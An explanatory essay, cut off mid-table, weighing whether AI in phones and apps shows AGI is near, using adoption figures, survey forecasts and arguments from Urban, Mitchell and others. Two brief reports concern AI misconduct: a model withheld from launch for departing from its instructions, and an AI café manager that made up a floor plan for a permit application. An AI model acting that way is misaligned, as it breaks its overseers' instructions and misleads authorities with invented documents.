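# Does the spread of machine learning into everyday devices mean artificial general intelligence is near?

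## What is spreading, and what would make it evidence

Machine learning is a way of making software that gets its behaviour from examples. To filter junk mail, a programmer would traditionally write rules about suspicious words and senders. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects many junk and ordinary messages and runs a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program sorts most of the messages correctly. The adjusted program is called a model. Phones, speakers, cars and apps now contain many such models, and many people take that as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI is an AI system, by most accounts still hypothetical, that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can. Whether the inference works depends on what has spread and on how likely the same spread would be if AGI were still far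 off.

### Narrow, general-purpose and general

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks without retraining. For example, the model behind a chat assistant can draft a complaint to a landlord and then repair a spreadsheet formula.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and it need not be on sale. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it departed from its instructions too often. A day later the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, which is much cheaper and nearly as advanced, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report.

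Others draw these lines differently. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, call nearly all current AI narrow, including chat models, because these models stay close to their trained skills and cannot, for instance, also learn to drive a car. They also report the opposite view, held by the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, that advanced chat models are already AGI because they are general. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that AGI also requires a certain standard of performance, so a model that writes unreliable code does not yet qualify. The IBM usage has a practical drawback because it puts face unlock and the model behind ChatGPT in the same category, and the difference between them matters a good deal to anyone looking for signs of AGI in a phone.

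Forecasts for AGI also vary with the definition, sometimes by decades. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", the corresponding date was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That is unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. They note that different framings of the same definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, which suggests that some of the gap comes from how people respond to survey questions.

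Both dates come from an older survey. According to Sarma and colleagues, by early 2026 the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fell in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. The survey still shows how much a timeline, meaning a forecast of when AGI will arrive, can depend on wording.

The definition of AGI also determines what wide use could show. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system has the capability, organisations deploy the system, and society changes as a result. If AGI means a capability, the number of people using AI is at most a clue to it, but if AGI means that machines actually do the work, wide use is part of what is being forecast.

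OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Bergmann and Downie point out that this can be read in the second way. They ask whether a system that rivals people at a job has outperformed anyone if nobody can deploy it for legal or social reasons. The answer is yes under the plainer definition of a system able to do most cognitive work.

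### Three meanings of "AI in everyday devices"

The phrase covers three quite different things, and the figures for one often end up in arguments about another.

The oldest kind of machine learning in everyday devices is the single-purpose learned feature, and face unlock is a typical example. When the owner sets it up, a trained network turns a scan of the face into a list of numbers, which the phone stores. At each later attempt, the network turns the new scan into numbers too, and the phone unlocks if the two lists are close enough. Photo sorting uses a similar method to group pictures with similar contents. Autocorrect ranks candidate words by how well they fit the keys the user pressed and the words that came before. All of these features are narrow AI in the strict sense. The face network cannot correct spelling, and making it better at recognizing faces does not change that.

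Counts of these features are hard to find, so this section uses the number of phones in use instead. TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025* reports a count by the market research firm Counterpoint that found eight manufacturers each had more than 200 million phones in active use in 2025, or more than 1.6 billion in total. Nearly every smartphone has a keyboard that predicts words, so the number of people carrying learned features is probably at least that large. The number of smartphones in use worldwide is now growing slowly, by only 2% in 2025.

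Small generative models that run on the device are newer. A generative model produces text, images or sound, whereas face unlock only gives a yes or a no. Phone makers can shrink one to fit in a handset, and the first such phones went on sale in late 2023. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025) estimated that more than half a billion had shipped by the third quarter of 2025 and projected that the total would reach a billion a year later.

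In its newer forecast, *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (June 2026), Counterpoint Research expects phones able to run generative models to rise from 36% of shipments in 2025 to 45% in 2026, or about 486 million of 1.08 billion phones. Adding those to the first 500 million gives 986 million, not counting the last quarter of 2025. A billion shipped by the end of 2026 is a fair guess, though it rests on a forecast and includes phones no longer in use.

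Those figures count phones that could run such a model, not people who use one. Tarun Pathak, a research director at Counterpoint Research, sees "a clear gap" between capable phones and phones whose owners regularly use the AI features, and he thinks the features don't yet give buyers a compelling reason to upgrade. Price partly explains how the phones spread. The extra memory needed to hold a model's parameters keeps them above $400 wholesale, so generative AI comes as standard on expensive phones, whether or not the buyer wanted it. Counterpoint's 2025 survey work found that nine in ten respondents were familiar with such phones, but familiarity reflects marketing at least as much as use.

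Other apps send each request to a large model in a data centre and display the reply. The phone doesn't run the model, so any phone with a connection will do. ChatGPT is the biggest of these apps. At a press briefing on December 2, 2026, OpenAI claimed more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which cites Business Insider. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the company's earlier figures of 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025.

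Google's assistant, Gemini, is in the same range. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October 2026 that the app had reached a billion users, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users.

| Assistant | Users the company claims | Counted per | Date of claim | Source |
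|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | week | December 2026 | Mediasat |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | month | October 2026 | Rijo |
| Meta AI | over 1 billion | month | autumn 2025 | TVN24 |

TVN24 warns against comparing monthly and weekly user counts directly. Someone who opens an app once in four weeks appears in the monthly count but not in most weekly ones, so the weekly measure is stricter. Adding the rows together would also count many people more than once, because they use more than one assistant.

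A count of users also doesn't show what they use. If every paying customer is also a weekly user, about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays. So far, only customers on paid plans have received OpenAI's "dots", which are AI agents that use software tools to take actions over many steps.

A user total counts people using the most capable model together with people using a cheaper one. It therefore cannot establish OpenAI's claim, made earlier in 2026 about its growth, that "frontier AI is becoming part of everyday life".

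The boundary between the second and third meanings is blurry in practice. Counterpoint Research finds that Gemini is behind Apple's rebuilt Siri and Samsung's Galaxy AI, though both companies also keep their own models on the device. Even a model that runs entirely on a phone is built elsewhere. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, expects more and more everyday AI to run on personal devices, with the core models still trained centrally and only the tailoring to each user done locally. His forecast rests on an analogy with computing's move from mainframes to desks. If he is right, the use of AI will move onto personal devices much more than its development will.

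### How far an observation should move a forecast

The usual measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against the claim, however striking it looks.

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Someone starts with a 20% probability that AGI will arrive within ten years (the prior). She thinks learned features would be common in devices with 95% probability if AGI is that near and 90% probability if it is not, a ratio of about 1.06. Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds that fit her beliefs. AGI is near in 200 of them, and 190 of those have the features. It is not near in the other 800, and 720 of those have the features. She sees the features on her phone, so she is in one of the 910 worlds that have them. AGI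 is near in 190 of those 910, or about 21%, so her forecast rises by about one percentage point.

With a ratio of 3 the same observation would carry real weight. The quick way to work this out is in odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which convert back to a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. Someone who began at 5% would end at about 14% on the same evidence, so two people can agree about the strength of a sign and still disagree about AGI.

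Examples of machine learning in phones, speakers, cars and doorbells are far from independent evidence. Once chips and training methods are cheap enough to put face unlock in a phone, they are cheap enough for a doorbell too, so most of the examples repeat one fact. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise the forecast from 20% to about 30%, but ten examples like these would raise it by much less.

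Another complication is that one piece of evidence can screen off another, meaning that once you know the first, the second adds no information. If you already had good test results for a model, its popularity might add nothing to your estimate of its ability.

Each of the three meanings needs its own ratio. Face unlock requires no general ability, so companies could have built it equally well if AGI were a century away. But a billion people a week use one model for unrelated purposes, and the ratio for that observation is open to argument.

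### Sign and cause

The discussion above treats wide use as a sign of how near AGI already is, but wide use might also bring AGI sooner, because subscriptions pay for computing power and conversations can supply training data. The spread of capable models might also make AGI's arrival more or less dangerous. Wide use could have these effects without being evidence that AGI is near.

If widespread use speeds up development, it is also evidence for early AGI, because worlds with heavy use will more often be worlds where AGI arrives early. That alone raises the likelihood ratio above 1. Anyone who claims that popularity shows AGI is near should therefore be able to say whether they mean that only a nearly general system could have become so popular, or that popularity is funding the next system. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other.

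Four views compete over what to make of the spread:

- **AI in everyday devices shows AGI is near.** Machines now do so many things that once took human intelligence, in so many places, that the remaining distance must be short.
- **Wide use says little about general ability.** Products spread because they are cheap and handy, which they can be without coming anywhere near the full range of human thought.
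- **AGI could arrive before it is widely used.** A laboratory could build a general system while the public is still using much weaker ones, so adoption is a poor clock.
- **Limited usefulness shows AGI is not near.** Systems close to human ability would already be doing far more of the world's paid work than today's do.

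## The view that AI in everyday devices shows AGI is near

The idea that everyday AI points to AGI dates back to at least 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that narrow AI was already at work throughout the economy and that this was a step towards human-level AI. In 2010 Aaron Saenz, a technology writer, described the world's narrow AI systems as a growing library of problem solving.

The blogger Tim Urban gave a widely read later version of this argument in *The AI Revolution* (2015), where he wanted readers to notice how much they already relied on "artificial narrow intelligence" (ANI). He listed spam filters, music recommendations, the Nest thermostat, the software that assigns arriving planes to gates, and the trading programs behind more than half of the shares traded on US markets. He called the phone "a little ANI factory" and wrote that each narrow advance "quietly adds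 another brick onto the road to AGI". He also borrowed Saenz's idea that narrow systems "are like the amino acids in the early Earth's primordial ooze", lifeless ingredients from which life emerged. Urban's list extends beyond machine learning, as it includes anti-lock brakes, which generally run on rules that engineers wrote.

In the essay's second part, also on Wait But Why, Urban took his date for AGI from a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom rather than working it out from any of this. The survey's median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance by 2040. Kurzweil's date was 2029. So "near" meant roughly 14 to 25 years when Urban was writing, and he had spent part of the essay explaining why the step from narrow to general AI is so hard. Everyday AI was one of several supports for his case. It enters the case through three arguments that need different premises.

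### Narrow skills as building blocks

In the amino acid and brick analogies, narrow skills are parts, and enough parts will make a whole. This reasoning depends on the premise that someone can combine narrow skills into a general one.

Some combinations of narrow AI programs do work. Urban's example is an app that lets someone speak a sentence in one language and hear it in another. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a second program translates the text, and a third reads out the result. But the app does only what its programmers set it up to do. Adding a spam filter and a chess program would not help it plan a holiday, because nothing in the app can work out which programs an unfamiliar task requires. That ability to choose and adapt is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, and combining narrow programs does not provide it.

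Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, objected to Urban's sentence about bricks. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and agreed with most of Urban's essay. But he thought many narrow advances, "probably most", would contribute nothing to AGI. Methods in AI have often done well at first, then reached a dead end and been replaced by unrelated ones. If he is right, much of the narrow AI in people's phones does not bring AGI closer.

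The later general-purpose models were each made by training a single network, not by combining specialised systems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers first train a large network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives a model with "a relatively narrow application". They then train it further to produce good answers to requests. The resulting model uses the same parameters to translate, summarise and write code.

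A weaker version of the building-block argument still holds, because some work on narrow AI has contributed to more general systems. The transformer, the network design behind most chat models, came out of research on machine translation, which was one of Urban's standard examples of narrow AI. Chat assistants also now use narrower tools such as web search, and the general model determines when to use them. But it is hard to tell in advance which narrow work will contribute, and the number of narrow products in use does not show how much work remains.

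### Everyday use as proof of ability

People who cite everyday use are right that a system millions of people rely on has passed a test that a demonstration cannot provide. The company chooses the inputs for a demonstration, but a product has to handle whatever it encounters in use, such as strong accents, bad lighting and spammers trying to get past the filter. Success in everyday use supports the view that AGI is near only if the ability it shows is the kind AGI requires.

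The spread of narrow AI products is mostly not evidence that AGI is near. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Urban himself gave the example of Pandora, a music service that could recommend songs but couldn't give dating advice. Its years of successful recommendations are evidence only of its ability to recommend music.

Wide use of a system doesn't always prove that it has human-level skill, even at its one task. Muehlhauser pointed out that in 2015 machine translation was useful for getting the gist of a foreign text, yet billions of dollars of effort had not produced a system as good as a mid-level human translator. People used it because it was free and instant, and a clumsy sentence was usually good enough. Wide use shows that a product's benefits outweigh its price and the trouble its mistakes cause, and that trouble can be as slight as skipping a badly chosen song.

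Heavy use is stronger evidence where mistakes are expensive, but that evidence still comes mainly from ordinary conditions. Urban himself gives a counterexample, the Flash Crash of 2010, when by his account an automated trading system reacted wrongly to an unexpected situation and briefly took $1 trillion off the stock market. Much of the difference between a general system and a narrow one is the ability to handle unexpected situations.

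### Faster spread as a sign of faster progress

Urban thought AGI might be close mainly because technology improves at an accelerating rate. The spread of AI can look like an example of that acceleration. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, compares AI's adoption with that of earlier technologies. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it. Personal computers took about 20 years to get from early adopters to most American homes. The internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. In the United States, 40% of employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier.

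These figures suggest that AGI is near only if the speed at which a technology spreads reflects the speed at which it improves. Appel and colleagues think rapid improvement probably helps AI spread, but they also credit the range of things it is already useful for, its use of existing digital infrastructure, and how easily people can use it by typing or speaking, without training. Electricity companies had to run a wire to every farm, while companies with chat assistants could reach anyone who already had a phone and a connection because of decades of earlier spending on networks and handsets. Any useful free app would probably have had much of the same advantage in speed.

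Urban's claim of general acceleration is also disputed. Muehlhauser described it as "heavily debated", since it might hold for information technology but not for energy or transport. According to Wait But Why, people who agree with Kurzweil compare their critics to those who dismissed the internet in 1985 because it was still small. The comparison is a little misleading, since the rapid growth after 1985 was largely in the number of people and machines online. Critics in Urban's account answer that each step towards intelligence may be much harder than the one before, which could cancel out the acceleration. Adoption figures can't settle that disagreement, because a product can keep spreading for years after its abilities stop improving.

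### One model with many uses

All three arguments are stronger when the model that spreads is general-purpose. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted on his blog, the novelist Robin Sloan declared "AGI is here!" and said that the exact date of its arrival no longer matters. He emphasizes the word "general". Earlier landmark systems, such as AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each had one purpose. Developers trained language models for a purpose too, but Sloan thinks the method and scale of that training produced the first models that people can use for almost anything.

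On this account, the number of devices hardly matters, because a billion phones with face unlock all have the same single skill. A single model that helps one person with a tax letter and another with a biology essay has shown some range, which narrow systems lacked. Such varied use is evidence of broad abilities because it is much more likely if a model has them than if it has only a few.

Chatterji and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, provide the largest body of evidence on the variety of ways people use ChatGPT. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and had language models sort the messages by topic so that no person read them. They left out business accounts, users under 18 and people who had opted out of sharing their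 messages for training.

Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts practical guidance, such as workout plans and tutoring, at around 29%. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36%. Chatterji and colleagues found that tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of messages, computer programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, though the number of work messages also more than tripled.

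Appel and colleagues analysed a million Claude conversations and found that 36% involved computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding. Education accounted for 12.4% and science for 7.2%, both up from eight months earlier, while the shares for management and business tasks had fallen.

Two later studies extend this work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the earlier paper, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and divides conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Writing was again a large part of work use. On 194 conversations, automatic sorting by purpose agreed well with human labels, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Sorting by what the user wanted from the exchange scored only 0.55, which is a reason for caution about fine distinctions in all such studies. *How Organizations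 Use AI* (2026) looks at companies six months after they adopt ChatGPT Enterprise and breaks their messages down by industry, job title and seniority, and the same employee can appear under several tasks in one week.

These studies make it very hard to describe the models as narrow in the way that face unlock is. They are weaker evidence of how general the models are, because the mix of tasks depends so much on the customers. Coding makes up more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide, though the models are the same. Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT use and coding-related tasks for 36% of Claude use, but this gap probably has more to do with who signs up than with what each model can do. The mix also depends on product features. The share of Claude conversations that involved searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% after Anthropic added web search.

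The uses may also be less varied than they seem. Chatterji and colleagues found that people in very different occupations ask ChatGPT for much the same kinds of help, with getting information, making decisions and solving problems near the top in almost every occupation. An optimist would take this as evidence of general intelligence, since managers, engineers and sales staff all need such help. A sceptic could reply that nearly all office jobs involve reading and writing, so a system limited to text would produce the same pattern. About two-thirds of writing requests are for editing, translating or otherwise reworking the user's own text. ChatGPT has also run on several models since its launch, so this breadth does not all come from a single model.

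The amount of work people delegate to AI is better evidence for the view. The share of Claude conversations in which the user delegates a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77% of use is automated, and the most common tasks tend to be relatively expensive. Appel and colleagues conclude that capability matters more than cost in what businesses use the model for. That supports the idea that use reflects ability, at least where paying customers depend on the results. But they caution that the rise in delegation could come from better models, from users learning to trust them, or from a change in who the users are. The measurement also depends on the classifier. The overall share of automated use was 45% when measured with an older Claude model and 49% with the newer one.

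Breadth of use is good evidence that a model can handle many kinds of task. But AGI also requires performance at a human standard, and the fact that people ask a model about legal problems doesn't show that its answers are as good as a lawyer's. Supporters of Sloan's position can argue that achieving this range was the hard part and that performance has been rising ever since. Evidence of varied use will do little to persuade people who think reliability is the hard part.

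### The release of ChatGPT

If wide use is itself a sign that AGI is near, a sudden jump in use should lead well-informed forecasters to expect AGI sooner, even when the technology has hardly changed. The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, is fairly close to such a case.

OpenAI built the first ChatGPT, released in November 2022, on a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. By then, developers had been able to pay for closely related models for months, and for the older GPT-3 since 2020. OpenAI mainly added further training for conversation and a free web page where anyone could try the result. ChatGPT had a very large audience within a year.

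The October 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues is one of a series that the research group AI Impacts runs among people who have published at leading AI venues, with surveys both before and after the release. Its main question is about unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so popularity should have affected their answers only as far as it was evidence of what machines could do. The surveys also ask separately about full automation of labour, meaning every occupation.

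| Answers given | Respondents | Publication venues sampled | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Some accounts give 2060 for the first task date, apparently because of rounding.)

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023. It had barely moved in the previous six years, from 2061 in the first survey in 2016, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Face unlock and smart speakers became common during those six years, so their arrival evidently did not persuade researchers that AGI was closer than they had thought. Researchers may still have taken these devices into account, since forecasters also leave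 a date unchanged when events go roughly as they expected.

ChatGPT's popularity, the growing ability of AI models, or both could have caused the 12-year shift. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, called the interval between them ["an eventful fourteen months"]. In March 2023, during that interval, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Researchers who answered in October 2023 had seen both a huge rise in use and a large rise in ability, and the survey can't show how much each contributed.

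AI Impacts also widened its sample from two publication venues to six, so some of the shift may come from asking different people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports the combined answers of that larger group.

A survey in January 2023, before GPT-4, would have been a cleaner test, but not a perfect one. Many researchers work on vision, robotics or theory and may never have tried GPT-3, so ChatGPT could have been their first direct experience of abilities that had existed for some time. Their forecasts might then have changed because a popular product brought old evidence to their attention, not because many other people were using it.

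AI Impacts' next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, avoids the change of venues. It covers answers from December 2024, when the forecast date for AI being able to do every task had moved earlier by another five years, to 2042. ChatGPT's audience had grown several times over since the previous survey, but the models had also improved again, so the effects of wider use and greater ability still can't be separated.

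Portfolio gives more reasons to treat the new date with caution. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied. AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws names from. Sarma and colleagues suggest a possible bias in the other direction, because surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. The date for every occupation is also still 56 years later than the date for every task. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions, which gives a later date than the headline figure.

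### How many people think AGI is close

Some researchers think that AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% answered that AGI exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five.

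In total, about two-thirds of the respondents thought AGI was already here or at most five years away. Yet 52.4% also thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both opinions. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same poll, treats the claim that AGI already exists as a sign that people still disagree about its definition. The 22.3% amounts to 23 of the 103 respondents, and the poll is much too small to weigh against the AI Impacts surveys.

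The general public seems to expect less from AI than specialists do. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project that puts the same questions to both groups, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. These questions are not about AGI itself, and a person can think that AGI is close but that offices will be slow to use it. Still, the results give little sign that using AI in phones and apps has made the public expect more than experts do. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories, who have a commercial interest in high expectations but also see models before they reach consumer devices.

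## The view that wide use says little about general ability

People who hold this view can accept that everyday AI works well and that more than a billion people use it. They object to the inference that because machines can now do some tasks, they will soon do everything. This objection is almost as old as AI research, and critics first raised it against programs that hardly anyone used.

### The first-step fallacy

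Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made an early version of the argument about machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), he wanted computers to take over parts of a translator's job, which would already have saved a lot of skilled time. He blamed the delay in doing this partly on researchers who would not give up their "pet idea" of fully automatic, high-quality translation. In a passage that Asia Times (2020) quotes, he accused them of misleading themselves and their sponsors into waiting for "the real thing", which was supposedly "just around the corner".

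His example was a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Many languages have different words for the two, and a translation program can't use the sentence's grammar to choose between them. It would need to know roughly how big things are. Researchers were making progress on dictionaries and grammar, but further progress there would not have supplied that knowledge.

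*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 2012 definition of the "first-step fallacy", a term Bar-Hillel coined. It is the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards true AI since their first programs, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is slightly closer to the moon, but taller trees will never get it there, and nothing it learns about climbing will help it build a rocket.

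Dreyfus had used a similar image forty years earlier. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he described some AI research as "tree-climbing with one's eyes on the moon". He argued that early successes mislead people, using as an example the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. The program could simplify a logic problem, for instance by ignoring the differences between connectives such as "and" and "or", then solve the simple version and use that solution as a plan for the full one. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had chosen what to ignore. They had therefore already done what he considered the first and hardest part of solving a problem, which was telling its essential parts from its inessential ones.

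Engineers set up the problems that much of the AI in phones solves. For example, they decided that unlocking a phone would mean comparing two lists of numbers, and they decided how close a match had to be. The neural network does its part very well, but that is hardly any evidence about whether a machine could have set up the problem.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people still commit the fallacy whenever a machine does something amazing. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Someone announced each of them as a step towards something much larger. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, describes the fallacy as the idea that progress in one domain "is ultimately progress toward domain general AI".

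According to Mitchell, researchers keep running into the problem of common sense, by which she means people's vast everyday knowledge and their ability to use it in new situations. In the 1980s, companies invested in "expert systems", programs made of rules written by human specialists. The specialists left out knowledge they didn't realize they were using, so the programs often failed when a case was slightly unusual. Her more recent example is self-driving cars. In 2016, *Business Insider* predicted that 10 million of them would be on the road by 2020. Driverless taxis did start carrying passengers in several cities, but later and in far smaller numbers.

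This history is good evidence that people in the field have often been overconfident. Simon, for example, declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But the history is weaker evidence about any particular new system. Pointing out the first-step fallacy removes one argument for thinking that AGI is near, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away, because some first steps do lead to further progress.

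### One model that does many tasks

The argument is hardest to apply to the products that have spread fastest. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this problem in a comment on a forum post by Eevee🔹 (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, which shared Mitchell's paper. He cited GPT-3's few-shot learning and called it "misguided" to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence. A user could type a few examples of a task, such as three polite sentences with their rude versions, and then add a fourth polite sentence. GPT-3 would often continue the pattern, although nobody had trained it for that task and its parameters did not change.

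Few-shot learning also partly addresses Dreyfus's objection. The user supplies the examples but does not say what matters about them, so the model has to pick out the relevant pattern. Ngo conceded that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. He also found the first fallacy Mitchell describes hard to evaluate because she discusses it so briefly.

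A forum post from the same year, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, accepts that the fallacy is real but makes two objections to Mitchell's use of it. The reviewer first argues that narrow methods often carry over to related problems. DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which learned several board games and Atari video games. The reviewer also argues that GPT-3 was already partly general, guessing that it had 1% of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001%. That would put GPT-3 fewer orders of magnitude from general intelligence than from the chess program. These percentages make sense only if narrow and general intelligence are on a continuum, which Mitchell denies.

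Later events have supported Ngo on another point. Mitchell had argued that tasks people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines, while walking down a crowded pavement is hard for them. Ngo replied that if chess and Go turned out to be easy, mathematics and physics might be too. Bill Benzon, another commenter, objected that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics is open-ended. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026, that it was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics.

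Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, did not change his forecast in response to that result. He expects models to become superhuman at mathematics because a computer can often check the answer, so developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce whatever worked. Running a company is much messier because the choices are open-ended, their effects take months to appear, and even afterwards it may be unclear which decisions were right.

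The company Andon Labs has tested AI models by putting them in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. In Stockholm, the AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Most new cafés fail under human owners too, so Wiblin considers it a partial success that the café operates at all.

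The first-step argument is as strong for single-purpose features as it was in 1959, but it is much weaker for general-purpose models, which have improved at translation, programming and mathematics at the same time. The remaining doubt is whether training on tasks with checkable answers also produces good judgement in messy ones. Wiblin calls this one of the main disagreements between people who expect AGI by about 2028 and people who expect it 15 or more years later. He knows of no published evidence that settles it.

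Many researchers shared some version of this doubt in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed nearly 500 researchers, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before AI agents became good enough for programmers to hand over whole projects. Someone can also think language models are insufficient for AGI and still regard them as one of its components, which would make them a step toward it.

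Sceptics rarely give numerical forecasts. In the discussion under Eevee🔹's post, Luke Muehlhauser complained that he couldn't tell whether Mitchell expected AGI earlier or later than the people who had published forecasts. Carl Shulman replied that she had sometimes mentioned timelines of more than a century, and in 2023 he linked to a tweet that he read as "vague backtracking". A warning against overconfidence is compatible with almost any arrival date for AGI, so it is hard to prove wrong.

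### Earlier products that spread

If wide use were a good sign that AGI is near, visible progress towards general systems should have followed earlier waves of "intelligent" products. Five of the best-known cases are below.

| Product | What spread | Claims at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy-logic appliances (Japan, around 1990) | Washing machines, rice cookers and cameras that adjusted their settings by degrees | Makers advertised human-like judgement | Fuzzy control became an ordinary engineering method |
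| Roomba (2002) | Tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners | iRobot called the first model an "Intelligent FloorVac" | Better navigation, still only for cleaning floors |
| Siri (2011) | A voice assistant on every new iPhone | Apple presented an assistant that understood what people meant | Mostly simple requests, until Apple rebuilt it with Google's Gemini |
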